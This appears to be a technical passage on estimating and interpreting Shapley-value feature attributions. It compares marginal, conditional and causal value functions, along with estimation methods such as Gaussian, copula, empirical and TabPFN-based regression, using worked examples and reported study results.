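In Jullum and colleagues' simulations with linear models, the difference between the two methods increased with the correlation between features. They also report a large difference for a nonlinear model with independent features and interactions between pairs of features from different groups. In theory the two methods agree exactly in that case, because each interaction involves two players under either method. The reported difference probably came from estimating each expectation with 1,000 random draws.

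Grouping hides how much each member contributes. The Owen value in the last row of the table keeps this information by dividing the credit among the groups first and then within each group. It averages a feature's contribution over the orderings in which each group's members are added consecutively. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends this type of attribution when several signals belong to the same body of evidence. The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer computes Owen values for a hierarchy of nested groups. With a balanced hierarchy, the computation needed for an exact result grows only with the square of the number of features. Under the marginal rule, however, dividing credit within a group of correlated features again requires querying the model on unrealistic inputs.

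### Other ways to change the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which both rules give the same attributions. When only features 2 and 3 are correlated, their sum and difference are independent, and

2·x2 + 3·x3 = 2.5·(x2 + x3) + 0.5·(x3 − x2)

At the row (1, 1, 1), the sum gets an attribution of 5 and the difference gets 0. For height and weight, the corresponding factors might be overall size and build. The attributions still depend on the choice of factors. Using x2 and the part of x3 that cannot be predicted from x2 gives 4.4 and 0.6 instead.

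Taufiq and colleagues keep the original features but average only over queries in a realistic region, which they identify with a classifier. In their test, this method reduced the share of rows where feature 2 had the larger attribution in the modified model from over 50% to about 10%. But for the original model, which ignores feature 2 everywhere, it gave feature 2 the larger attribution in 4% of rows, compared with none under the marginal rule and over 30% under the conditional rule. A smaller region protects better against unrealistic queries but moves the attributions further from the marginal ones.

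Caraker and colleagues average the attributions over independently trained models to reduce the instability from retraining. They report that averaging over 25 or more models reduces the rate of flipped rankings to below 1%, with equally informative features listed as tied. The average describes which features models trained this way tend to use, so it may not match the attributions for the single model that made the prediction.

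When features are strongly correlated, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both the attributions computed by drawing values from the whole data set and those computed by drawing values from similar rows. In its tests on random forests, using similar rows instead of the whole data set changed the feature rankings moderately.

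## How the conditional value function is estimated from data

For the conditional value function, v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the absent values must be drawn from their distribution given the known ones, so the analyst has to estimate from data how the features depend on one another. The marginal value function doesn't need this step, because any background row can supply the absent values. Errors in the estimate carry over into the attributions, and evaluating more coalitions does not remove them.

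### Too few matching rows

The most direct estimate of v(S) averages the predictions for the data rows that agree with the explained row on every feature in S. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and independent features with ten equally common values each. About 1,000 rows match the explained row on a given feature and about ten match on three given features, but usually none match on five.

With continuous features such as income, often no other row matches the explained row on even one feature. If the explained row is in the data, it is then the only match for every non-empty coalition S, so v(S) = f(x). The first feature in any ordering gets the whole difference from the average prediction, so every attribution is [f(x) − v(∅)]/d, regardless of the model.

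*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the model f = 10·x2, two independent features and 100 rows. The explained row is (5, 1), and no other row shares either value. Exact matching gives each feature an attribution of 5, although the model ignores x1 and the correct attributions are 0 for x1 and 10 for x2.

Each coalition also needs its own conditional distribution, so ten features require 1,022 of them. Sampling coalitions reduces this number, but each sampled coalition may require fitting a new model as well as querying the one being explained.

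### Drawing the absent values or predicting the output

Monte Carlo methods fit a distribution to the features. For each coalition, they draw K sets of absent values u₁, …, u_K from that distribution, given the known values, and average the outputs:

v̂(S) = (1/K) Σₖ f(x_S, uₖ)

Regression methods estimate v(S) without modeling the distribution of the features. Among all functions of the known features, the conditional expectation predicts the model's output f(X) with the smallest mean squared error. The analyst can therefore train a regression model g_S to predict f(X) from the features in S, and use g_S(x_S) as the estimate of v(S).

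A distribution fitted once works for every predictor trained on the same table, but each explanation takes K queries of f per coalition. The regression approach queries f only once for each training row, so it never uses unrealistic combinations of values, but the analyst has to retrain the regression for every new predictor.

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, timed both approaches on 250 predictions of a predictor with eight features. Drawing 250 sets of values per coalition from a normal distribution required 15.9 million queries to the predictor and took 37 minutes of processor time, nearly all for the queries. One of the regression methods trained its 254 models in under two minutes and explained all 250 predictions in less than a second. The difference depends on the predictor's speed. For a linear model,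 the same number of queries took about three seconds.

### Normal distributions, copulas and similar rows

Aas and colleagues proposed three Monte Carlo methods. The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix G. Let U be the set of absent features. Given the known values, the absent ones are also normal, with

mean = μ_U + G_US G_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

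covariance = G_UU − G_US G_SS⁻¹ G_SU

where G_US contains the covariances between absent and known features, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. For two standard normal features with correlation 0.8 and x1 = 1, the formulas give x2 a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. One estimate of μ and G covers every coalition. With ten features, the analyst estimates 65 numbers instead of 1,022 separate distributions. If the predictor is linear, v(S) is its output at the conditional mean, so she does not need random draws at all.

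The Gaussian copula method drops the assumption that each feature is normal on its own. It converts each value to the normal score with the same percentile, draws the scores of the absent features using the formulas above, and converts them back to the original scales. If a customer's income is at the 97.5th percentile (a score of 1.96) and the scores for income and savings have correlation 0.8, the customer's savings score has a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the median draw is at the 94th percentile of savings. The method still assumes that the scores are jointly normal. This assumption fails, for example, if extreme values of several features tend to occur together.

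The empirical method takes the absent values from data rows that resemble the explained row. For a row bᵢ it computes the distance

Dᵢ = √[ (x_S − bᵢ,_S)ᵀ G_SS⁻¹ (x_S − bᵢ,_S) / |S| ]

and the weight

wᵢ = exp( −Dᵢ² / (2σ²) )

The estimate is the weighted average

v̂(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ f(x_S, bᵢ,_U) / Σᵢ wᵢ

and it can leave out the rows with the smallest weights. The bandwidth σ determines how similar a row has to be. A small σ relies on a few close rows and gives a noisy estimate. A large σ brings in rows that fit the known values less well, and as σ grows, the result approaches the marginal value function.

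As the coalition S grows, fewer rows are similar to the explained row on all its features. With 2,000 rows of normally distributed features, a kernel bandwidth of σ = 0.1, and an explained row with average values, the total weight equals that of about 200 exact matches if S has one feature and ten if it has three. It falls to one match with five features and 0.03 with nine. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried a combined method, which uses similar rows for coalitions of up to three features and one of the two Gaussian methods for larger ones.

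### How much error the independence assumption causes

Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, for which they could compute the true conditional attributions. They evaluated every coalition, so none of the error came from sampling coalitions. Each experiment used ten training sets of 2,000 rows and 1,000 explained predictions in total.

The three-feature experiments covered three kinds of dependence: normal features with correlations from 0 to 0.98, skewed features with frequent extreme values, and features that form two clusters set progressively farther apart. The models being explained were a linear model and boosted trees. For the linear model with normal features, the independence assumption worked well at a correlation of 0, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was best for normal features, and the empirical method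 was best for the two clusters, which a single normal distribution cannot describe.

In one experiment with ten skewed features and boosted trees, the mean absolute errors per attribution were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Independence assumption | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP, using branch weights | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Empirical and Gaussian copula combined | 0.236 |
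| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best method removed 83% of the error from assuming that features are independent. TreeSHAP's approximation of the conditional value function was no more accurate than that assumption. Error here is the distance from the conditional attributions, so these results do not show that marginal attributions are wrong when the marginal value function is the intended target.

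Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features. The combined method and the independence assumption gave similar attributions for features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different ones for features correlated with many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under the independence assumption. The true attributions are unknown, so the example shows only how much the attributions can depend on the method.

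### Trees, neural networks and regression

Later methods make weaker assumptions about the distribution or avoid modelling it:

- Conditional inference trees use the known features to divide the data into groups of rows with similar absent values, then draw from the group that the explained row falls into. They can handle categories such as occupation, but each coalition needs its own tree.
- VAEAC is a neural network that learns to fill random gaps in a row. One network can draw absent values for every coalition.
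- Separate regression trains one model per coalition, and the analyst can choose any type of regression.
- Shared regression trains a single model for all coalitions. Its input consists of the known values, zeros in place of the absent ones, and d indicators that mark which values are absent. In the fullest version, each training row appears once per coalition, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with eight features and 65.5 million with 16.

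Olsen and colleagues compared these methods on eight normally distributed features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the predictors ranged from a linear model to additive models with curved effects and interactions. They trained on 1,000 rows and again evaluated every coalition.

The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected when their assumption holds. Conditional inference trees and VAEAC generally came next at low and moderate correlations. Separate regression improved as the correlation rose, especially with projection pursuit regression, which adds smooth functions of weighted sums of the features. Assuming independence was accurate when the features were independent, but it was often the least accurate method when they were highly correlated.

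The Gaussian method's advantage depended on the data. When Olsen and colleagues generated features from a skewed distribution with nonlinear dependence, the Gaussian method became less accurate, and only a method that assumed the correct distribution outperformed VAEAC.

Separate regression worked best when the regression had the same form as the predictor. For a linear predictor of correlated features, separate linear regressions were the best method. They did poorly when the predictor included products of features, because they could not represent the curved conditional expectations. With only 100 training rows, assuming that the features were independent became more competitive, because there was too little data to learn the dependence between them well.

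### One pretrained model for every coalition

Separate regression becomes slow if every coalition needs a carefully tuned model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the training rows, their target values and the new rows as a single input, and returns predictions for the new rows without changing its weights.

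To estimate v(S), the analyst gives TabPFN only the columns in S, with the predictor's outputs as the target. She runs the same network again for every coalition, using that coalition's columns, without training or tuning it.

Olsen and Christensen also tried giving TabPFN the complete training table once and marking the absent features as missing in the row being explained. This worked badly, probably because the synthetic tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding training rows with the same gaps helped, but the input could hold only about 50,000 rows, which is nearly 400 per coalition with seven features and only three with 14.

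In a repeat of one of the simulations with eight normally distributed features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, whether separate or shared. The Gaussian methods were still more accurate because their assumption of normally distributed features was correct.

### Comparing methods without knowing the answer

For real data, the true v(S) is unknown. Both studies therefore score each method by how well its estimates predict the model's output:

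MSE_v = average over coalitions S and test rows x of [ f(x) − v̂(S, x) ]²

The expected score is the squared error of v̂ plus the variation in f that the known features cannot predict. That variation is the same for every method, so a lower score means a better estimate of v. But its size is unknown, so the score does not show how close an estimate is to the true v. Errors in different coalitions can also cancel in the Shapley formula, so a better estimate of v does not guarantee more accurate attributions. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, however, methods with lower scores generally had more accurate attributions.

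The next table compares the scores on data about shellfish (Abalone), diabetes patients, red wine and incomes (Adult). Abalone appears with and without its one categorical feature. The TabPFN column gives the range over six versions that use a separate run for each coalition:

| Data set | Features | Predictor | Independence assumption | VAEAC | Best earlier separate regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
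| Abalone, continuous | 7 | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.169 | 1.135–1.138 |
| Abalone, all | 8 | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.185 | 1.142–1.148 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Linear | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.125–0.126 |
| Red wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Adult | 14 | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029–0.030 |

TabPFN had the best scores on both versions of Abalone and matched or slightly beat the best earlier method on Diabetes. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse than the best method on the other datasets, which is accurate for Adult but not for Red wine. On Red wine, its best version closed only about a fifth of the gap between the independence assumption and separate random forests, and its worst version closed none. The wine predictor is a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN seems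 to suit smooth predictors better.

How much time TabPFN saves also depends on the method it is compared with. On the full Abalone data, TabPFN took one to four minutes and VAEAC took almost 12 hours, but projection pursuit regression took less than four minutes and scored nearly as well as VAEAC. On Adult, TabPFN took between 11 hours and three days, while separate boosted trees took 35 days. These times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

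### Errors that more coalitions cannot remove

Zhao and colleagues divide the error in the attributions into two parts:

φ̂ₙ − φ = (φ̂ₙ − φ̂_∞) + (φ̂_∞ − φ)

Let φ̂ₙ be the attribution estimated from n data rows, φ̂_∞ the attribution the same method would give with unlimited rows, and φ the true conditional attribution. Observation bias is the difference between φ̂ₙ and φ̂_∞, and structural bias is the difference between φ̂_∞ and φ. More data reduces observation bias, but only a better method can reduce structural bias. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce either bias.

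A small example shows structural bias. Suppose x1 is standard normal, x2 = x1², f = x2, and the row to explain is (2, 4). The average prediction is 1. Either feature alone determines the prediction, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 4 and the correct attributions are (1.5, 1.5). The Gaussian method treats x1 and x2 as independent because their correlation is 0, so it sets v({1}) to 1 and returns (0, 3). The Gaussian copula has the same bias because the normal scores are also uncorrelated.

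*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* proves a limit on the bias from assuming the wrong copula family, for a measure of importance averaged over all rows. If the predictor is bounded and the features satisfy certain smoothness conditions, the bias is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the true copula and the closest one in the assumed family. The bias is zero if the family contains the true copula. Otherwise, a confidence interval computed from the fitted copula will centre on the wrong value even in a very large sample.

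Zhao and colleagues call an explanation under-informative when structural bias is large, because the method then tends to miss information that features share. They call it over-informative when observation bias is large, because the method then finds patterns in noise. Matching on the outlier with x1 = 5 gave an over-informative explanation. A regression can produce either kind, by being too rigid or by fitting its training rows too closely.

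Extreme underfitting and extreme overfitting give the same attributions. If every g_S is so rigid that it always returns the average prediction, the last feature in each ordering gets all the credit. If every g_S has memorised the explained row, the first feature gets all the credit. Averaging over orderings splits the credit equally in both cases, so an analyst who sees nearly equal attributions cannot tell which mistake caused them.

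Zhao and colleagues looked for both problems in boosted-tree models of bicycle rentals and census incomes. In the bicycle data, temperature and "feeling temperature" have a correlation of 0.99. Methods that fill absent features without regard to the known values gave the actual temperature much more credit than the feeling temperature, while a shared neural network gave the two similar amounts. In the census data, Zhao and colleagues included weekly working time in both hours and minutes. The same methods gave the minutes no credit. The shared network credited both columns, but unequally even though they contain identical information, so its conditional estimates were still imperfect.

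The network was more sensitive to the amount of data. Attributions under the marginal value function stabilized at about 1,000 rows, but on the census data, the network's attributions at 10,000 rows still differed noticeably from those based on all 32,561.

Zhao and colleagues then added a column of pure noise that was usually near 0 but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being near 10. The training data would contain only about 33 such rows for the census data set and 15 for the bicycle data set. When the explained row had one of these rare values, the network gave the noise column high importance on both data sets. A good score on an average measure such as MSE_v can hide this failure because it affects so few rows.

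### What shapr computes and reports

The shapr package (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025, *shapr*) offers all of these methods except TabPFN, and a companion package called shaprpy makes them available in Python. The analyst has to choose the method and supply the average prediction v(∅), for which Jullum and colleagues suggest the mean outcome in the training data. The Monte Carlo methods use 1,000 draws per coalition by default.

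For each prediction, shapr returns the attributions and their standard deviations, and it reports MSE_v for the chosen method. When it explains several predictions together, it stops sampling coalitions once at least half of the predictions meet the accuracy target, so the rest may still miss it.

The standard deviations measure only the error from sampling coalitions. In the example with x2 = x1², shapr would evaluate both intermediate coalitions, so there would be no coalition-sampling error, even if the analyst had chosen the Gaussian method and got (0, 3). Comparing MSE_v across methods would reveal the problem, because it would be about 1 for the Gaussian method and close to 0 for a flexible regression with enough data.

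## Whether the attributions explain the model or the data

Even without estimation error, marginal and conditional attributions usually disagree when features are correlated, so the analyst must choose which to report. Supporters of the marginal rule want attributions to describe the function f, so a feature that f doesn't use must get zero. Supporters of the conditional rule want them to describe how f behaves on real data, where one feature carries information about another. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call the first aim being "true to the model" and the second being "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for.

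### Setting an input is an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f(x1, x2) = x1 on data where x2 always equals x1 and both are equally often 0 or 1. At the row (1, 1), the conditional rule gives x2 half of the credit and the marginal rule gives it none. Janzing and colleagues regard x2 as obviously irrelevant because changing it never changes the output.

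Their causal argument starts by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers that somebody enters into the program. In the world, education may affect income. Inside the program, overwriting the education field leaves the income field as it was. The inputs affect the output but not one another. Judea Pearl's do-operator describes this kind of change: do(X_S = x_S) sets the variables in S from outside, which cuts their links to whatever normally determines them. For the inputs of a program,

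E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The absent inputs stay correlated with one another, but not with the inputs in S. The equation holds for any causal relations between the real characteristics, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that Shapley values should be computed with the marginal value function, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation to the conditional one. In their view, Aas and colleagues' method gives more accurate estimates of the conditional value function, but that is the wrong quantity to estimate.

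The argument is convincing if the analyst wants to know how the output responds when somebody changes the inputs, but it doesn't show that she should want to know this. The paper's numerical tests don't settle the matter either. Janzing and colleagues simulated linear models with three and ten normally distributed features. They also fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data, using three randomly chosen measurements to predict a fourth, and repeated this 1,000 times. In every test they measured errors against βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so conditional attributions counted as wrong wherever they differed from this value.

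### Zero credit for unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the same intuition into an axiom. Shapley's dummy axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the value function v, but theirs requires zero for any feature that never changes the output of the model f. The conditional rule satisfies only Shapley's axiom.

In their example, the model is f = y². Almost all rows in the data are (x, y) = (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction are (5, 5). The prediction for (5, 5) is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Either feature alone identifies the rare row, so each gets half of the difference, 11.25, although the model never uses x. If the law forbade the model from using x, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

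Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a sparse linear model to predict disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the other seven still got non-zero conditional attributions. This is weaker evidence than the constructed example, because the estimates came from exact matching, which fails for continuous measurements. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise would make all ten attributions identical. They also tried counting patients as matches if their values were close enough, but the attributions then depended on the cutoff for closeness.

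Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using a single baseline row as the background, and they prove that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms about the model f. The marginal rule also violates their axioms when the background is a whole population. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where each feature is 1 or 2, independently of the other. If 90% of people have x1 = 2 and half have x2 = 2, the attributions at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5, although f treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction. Both sides accept some axioms about f and reject others, depending on what they want the attributions to mean.

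### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues object that the marginal rule bases explanations on inputs that cannot occur, such as a tall adult with a child's weight. Frye and colleagues make the same objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The conditional rule uses only inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same explanation.

Rozenfeld replies that this is a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, which analysts can often remedy at least partly. He considers the conditional rule flawed in principle. The possibility of a remedy may reassure a developer who can retrain the model, but an outside auditor has to explain the model as it is. It matters more to her whether the model will receive unusual inputs. If applicants can submit any combination of values, she has to examine the model's output on strange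 rows too, but that output has no consequences if the model will only ever receive ordinary ones.

Another argument for conditioning concerns proxies, features that stand in for one the model is not supposed to use. A lender can delete sex from the table and still get a model that infers it from occupation and shopping habits. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that conditional attributions can expose this dependence by giving credit to the deleted feature, which marginal attributions cannot do because the model doesn't use that feature. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, also acknowledge the security risk that somebody can manipulate a model's output on unrealistic rows so that marginal attributions hide its bias.

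But a nonzero attribution for a deleted feature doesn't show that the model uses a proxy for it. For the model f = x1, a correlated feature x2 gets the same conditional attribution whether x1 is a legitimate measure of ability to repay or a proxy for sex. Chen, Janizek and colleagues concede that simply checking correlations would also find proxies.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for proxies without attributing any part of a decision to the protected attribute itself. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict a person's group from the Shapley attributions of the model's decisions. If it does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. The test can detect two opposite biases that cancel in the final predictions, which a comparison of acceptance rates would miss. But it also detects ordinary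 group differences. In a linear model, the marginal attribution of education rises or falls with education, so the classifier will succeed whenever the groups differ in education. Ferrara's definition of equal treatment rules out such indirect dependence, but an auditor who considers education a fair criterion would not call this dependence discrimination.

### Three experiments on choosing by purpose

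Chen, Janizek and colleagues supported their position with three experiments on real data, all with linear or logistic models.

In the mortality experiment, body mass index received credit in the conditional attributions although the model didn't use it. The data covered 25,535 people, and the model ranked a person who died above one who survived about 77% of the time. Before Chen, Janizek and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation, the conditional attributions of the model's four features differed only slightly from the marginal ones.

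This experiment shows that the rules differ, but it does not test which is better because it has no correct answer to compare them against. It also shows that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even columns that are not inputs to the model, so she has to justify her choice of columns as well as the value function.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. They measured success by how far this lowered the predicted log odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to that of repayment. Logistic regression is linear on this scale. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional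 one.

This result follows from the algebra of linear models. Setting feature i to its average lowers the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal attribution. Changing the features with the largest marginal attributions first is therefore the best possible order for any dataset, and the conditional ranking could at most have tied with it.

A small example shows how conditional attributions can do worse on this measure. Let f = x1, let both features be standard normal with correlation 0.8, and take the row (0.5, 1). The conditional attributions are 0.1 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. An applicant who follows them starts with x2, which has no effect on the prediction, while setting x1 to its mean of 0 would have lowered the prediction by 0.5. The measure suits an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form raised her score. It is less suitable as a guide to action because it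 assumes she can change one feature while the others stay the same. Paying off a debt, for example, may also change her savings and her number of open accounts.

For the gene experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions over many patients. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order.

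Here the measure favors attributions that spread credit across correlated features. Suppose gene A causes the response, gene B has correlation 0.9 with A, and the Lasso model has kept only B. The marginal rule gives A zero attribution. Under the conditional rule, with standard normal features, the attributions have a standard deviation of 0.45 for A and 0.63 for B, so the true cause appears in the ranking, but below B. If the model had correctly kept A instead, the same calculation would have put the irrelevant gene B in second place. Conditional attributions therefore help a biologist who would rather test some irrelevant genes than miss a relevant one, but she cannot use them to determine which of two correlated genes matters.

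Chen, Janizek and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear regression with an additional penalty that spreads weight among correlated features. The Elastic Net's marginal attributions found more causal genes than the Lasso's marginal attributions, and about as many as the Lasso's conditional attributions. Estimating the matrices for the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

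This is evidence against the simple view that scientific discovery calls for the conditional rule. The marginal attributions had done badly because the Lasso had dropped informative genes, and training the model differently solved the problem. A scientist who trains her own model can use this solution, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

The label "true to the data" is also a little misleading. Michiels and colleagues point out that conditional attributions still describe the model, because they divide up its prediction. If the model has not learned a gene's effect on the response, neither rule can recover that effect.

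### Combining the two rules

Michiels and colleagues propose splitting the conditional attribution so that one explanation covers both the model and the data. They consider the model f = x1 in two settings. In a court, x1 is a previous conviction, x2 is race, and the model predicts reoffending. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity, and the model predicts a heart attack. They argue that the defendant needs to see that the model doesn't use race, while the patient should learn that losing weight might lower his heart rate and therefore his predicted risk.

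Suppose that feature i arrives after the features in P and before those in R. The amount it adds to the conditional value function is the sum of two parts:

direct part = E[ f(x_P, xᵢ, X_R) | x_P ] − E[ f(X) | x_P ]

dependence part = E[ f(X) | x_P, xᵢ ] − E[ f(x_P, xᵢ, X_R) | x_P ]

The direct part measures the effect of entering xᵢ into the model while leaving the distribution of the later features unchanged. The dependence part measures the effect of then conditioning that distribution on xᵢ. The averages of the two parts over all orderings add up to the conditional attribution.

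In Michiels and colleagues' example, x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 70% of cases. At the row (1, 1), the model f = x1 gives:

| Feature | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution | Direct part | Dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The direct part of x1 is smaller than its marginal attribution because x2 sometimes comes first. When it does, the expected prediction is already 0.7 instead of 0.5, so x1 adds less.

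The direct part is always zero for a feature that the model doesn't use, but it can also be zero for a feature that the model does use. In the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standard normal features that have correlation 0.8, the direct effect of x1 at the row (1, 1) is −0.6 if x1 is added before x2 and 0.6 if it is added after. The direct part is the average of the two, which is 0 even though the model depends strongly on x1.

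Michiels and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with a linear model of house prices and 200 randomly chosen towns near Boston. They replaced the features that most lowered a town's predicted price with their averages and measured how much the prediction rose. Marginal attributions gave the best order, followed by the direct parts, and conditional attributions were clearly worst. The researchers then set each feature to its expected value given the features not yet changed, which they consider a more realistic improvement for a town. This time the direct parts gave the best order. Both results follow from the formulas for a linear model. The best-performing rule depends on how the experimenter replaces the values, so tests of this kind cannot establish which rule is right.

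The decomposition also takes more work to estimate. KernelSHAP's regression cannot compute the two parts, so Michiels and colleagues estimate the direct part by sampling orderings and drawing one set of values for the absent features in each. They then subtract it from the conditional attribution to get the other part. They need a model of how the features depend on one another, and any error in that model affects both parts.

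*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a different compromise. It defines the value of a coalition as the model's output on a row completed from a baseline, multiplied by the probability density of that row, so outputs on impossible rows count as zero. A feature is guaranteed to get no credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. For the model f = x1 on two identical columns, with the baseline (0, 0), the row (1, 1) has probability 0.5 and each feature gets 0.25. The attributions add up to 0.5 although the prediction rises by 1, because they divide the change in the product of output and density. A change in that product is harder to explain to a loan applicant than a change in the prediction.

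### Adding causal knowledge

In the hospital example, the patient wants to know what would happen if he lost weight. The dependence part cannot tell him, because it would be just as large if a high heart rate caused obesity or if a third condition caused both. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues apply the same expression to the program's inputs, while Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real characteristics, so that setting one feature also changes the features it causes. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal attributions capture only direct effects, and so give no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts entirely through other features.

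Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but average only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. The table compares the methods for the model f = x2 at the row (1, 1), where both features have mean 0 and learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.8. The attributions are for x1 and x2 in that order:

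| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| x2 causes x1 | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A common cause | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because neither rule uses information about what causes what. In the causal attributions, x1 gets credit only when changing x1 would change x2.

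Heskes and colleagues compared a model's predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington for two days, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals for each. The marginal attributions gave almost all the credit to temperature on both days. The causal attributions assume that the season affects the weather, and 13 °C is warm for December, so they divided the credit between season and temperature differently for the two days. The asymmetric attributions gave most of the credit to the season.

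Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that x1 comes before x2 causally, the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, even if x1 has no effect on x2. Causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each.

Causal Shapley values require causal knowledge, which Heskes and colleagues reduce to a partial ordering of the features and a judgement about whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or affect one another. The analyst still has to estimate conditional distributions, and more data will not correct a wrong ordering.

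Rozenfeld uses this framework to argue against the conditional rule. When x1 causes x2, giving the root cause full credit for its indirect effect produces (0.8, 0.2) in the example above. When x2 causes x1, the result is (0, 1). The conditional attribution, (0.4, 0.6), is the average of the two. He concludes that using the conditional rule amounts to assuming causation in both directions at once and mistaking correlation for causation.

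The arithmetic is right, but it follows from the definition. With two features, the Shapley value is the average over two orderings, and each ordering matches one causal direction. The objection applies to anyone who cites obesity's positive conditional attribution as evidence that losing weight will lower the patient's risk. An analyst who reads the attribution as the information a feature provides about the prediction avoids the objection because she makes no causal claim.

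Two later methods use more detailed causal information. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns a causal graph from the data, estimates each feature's total effect on the target, and weights the attributions by these effects. This mixes the model's reliance on a feature with the feature's effect on the real outcome, so a feature with little estimated effect loses credit even if the model relies on it heavily. An auditor would particularly want to know about such a feature. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the features. Each feature's attribution is the sum over its outgoing arrows, and the total still satisfies efficiency. If the graph is right, this shows the routes by which a feature acts.

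### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree about which rule is standard. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal rule as dominant in recent work, while Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional rule had become standard. In September, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* called the choice unsettled and treated the rules as measuring different things: the effect of intervening on a feature, and the information the feature carries about the prediction in the population.

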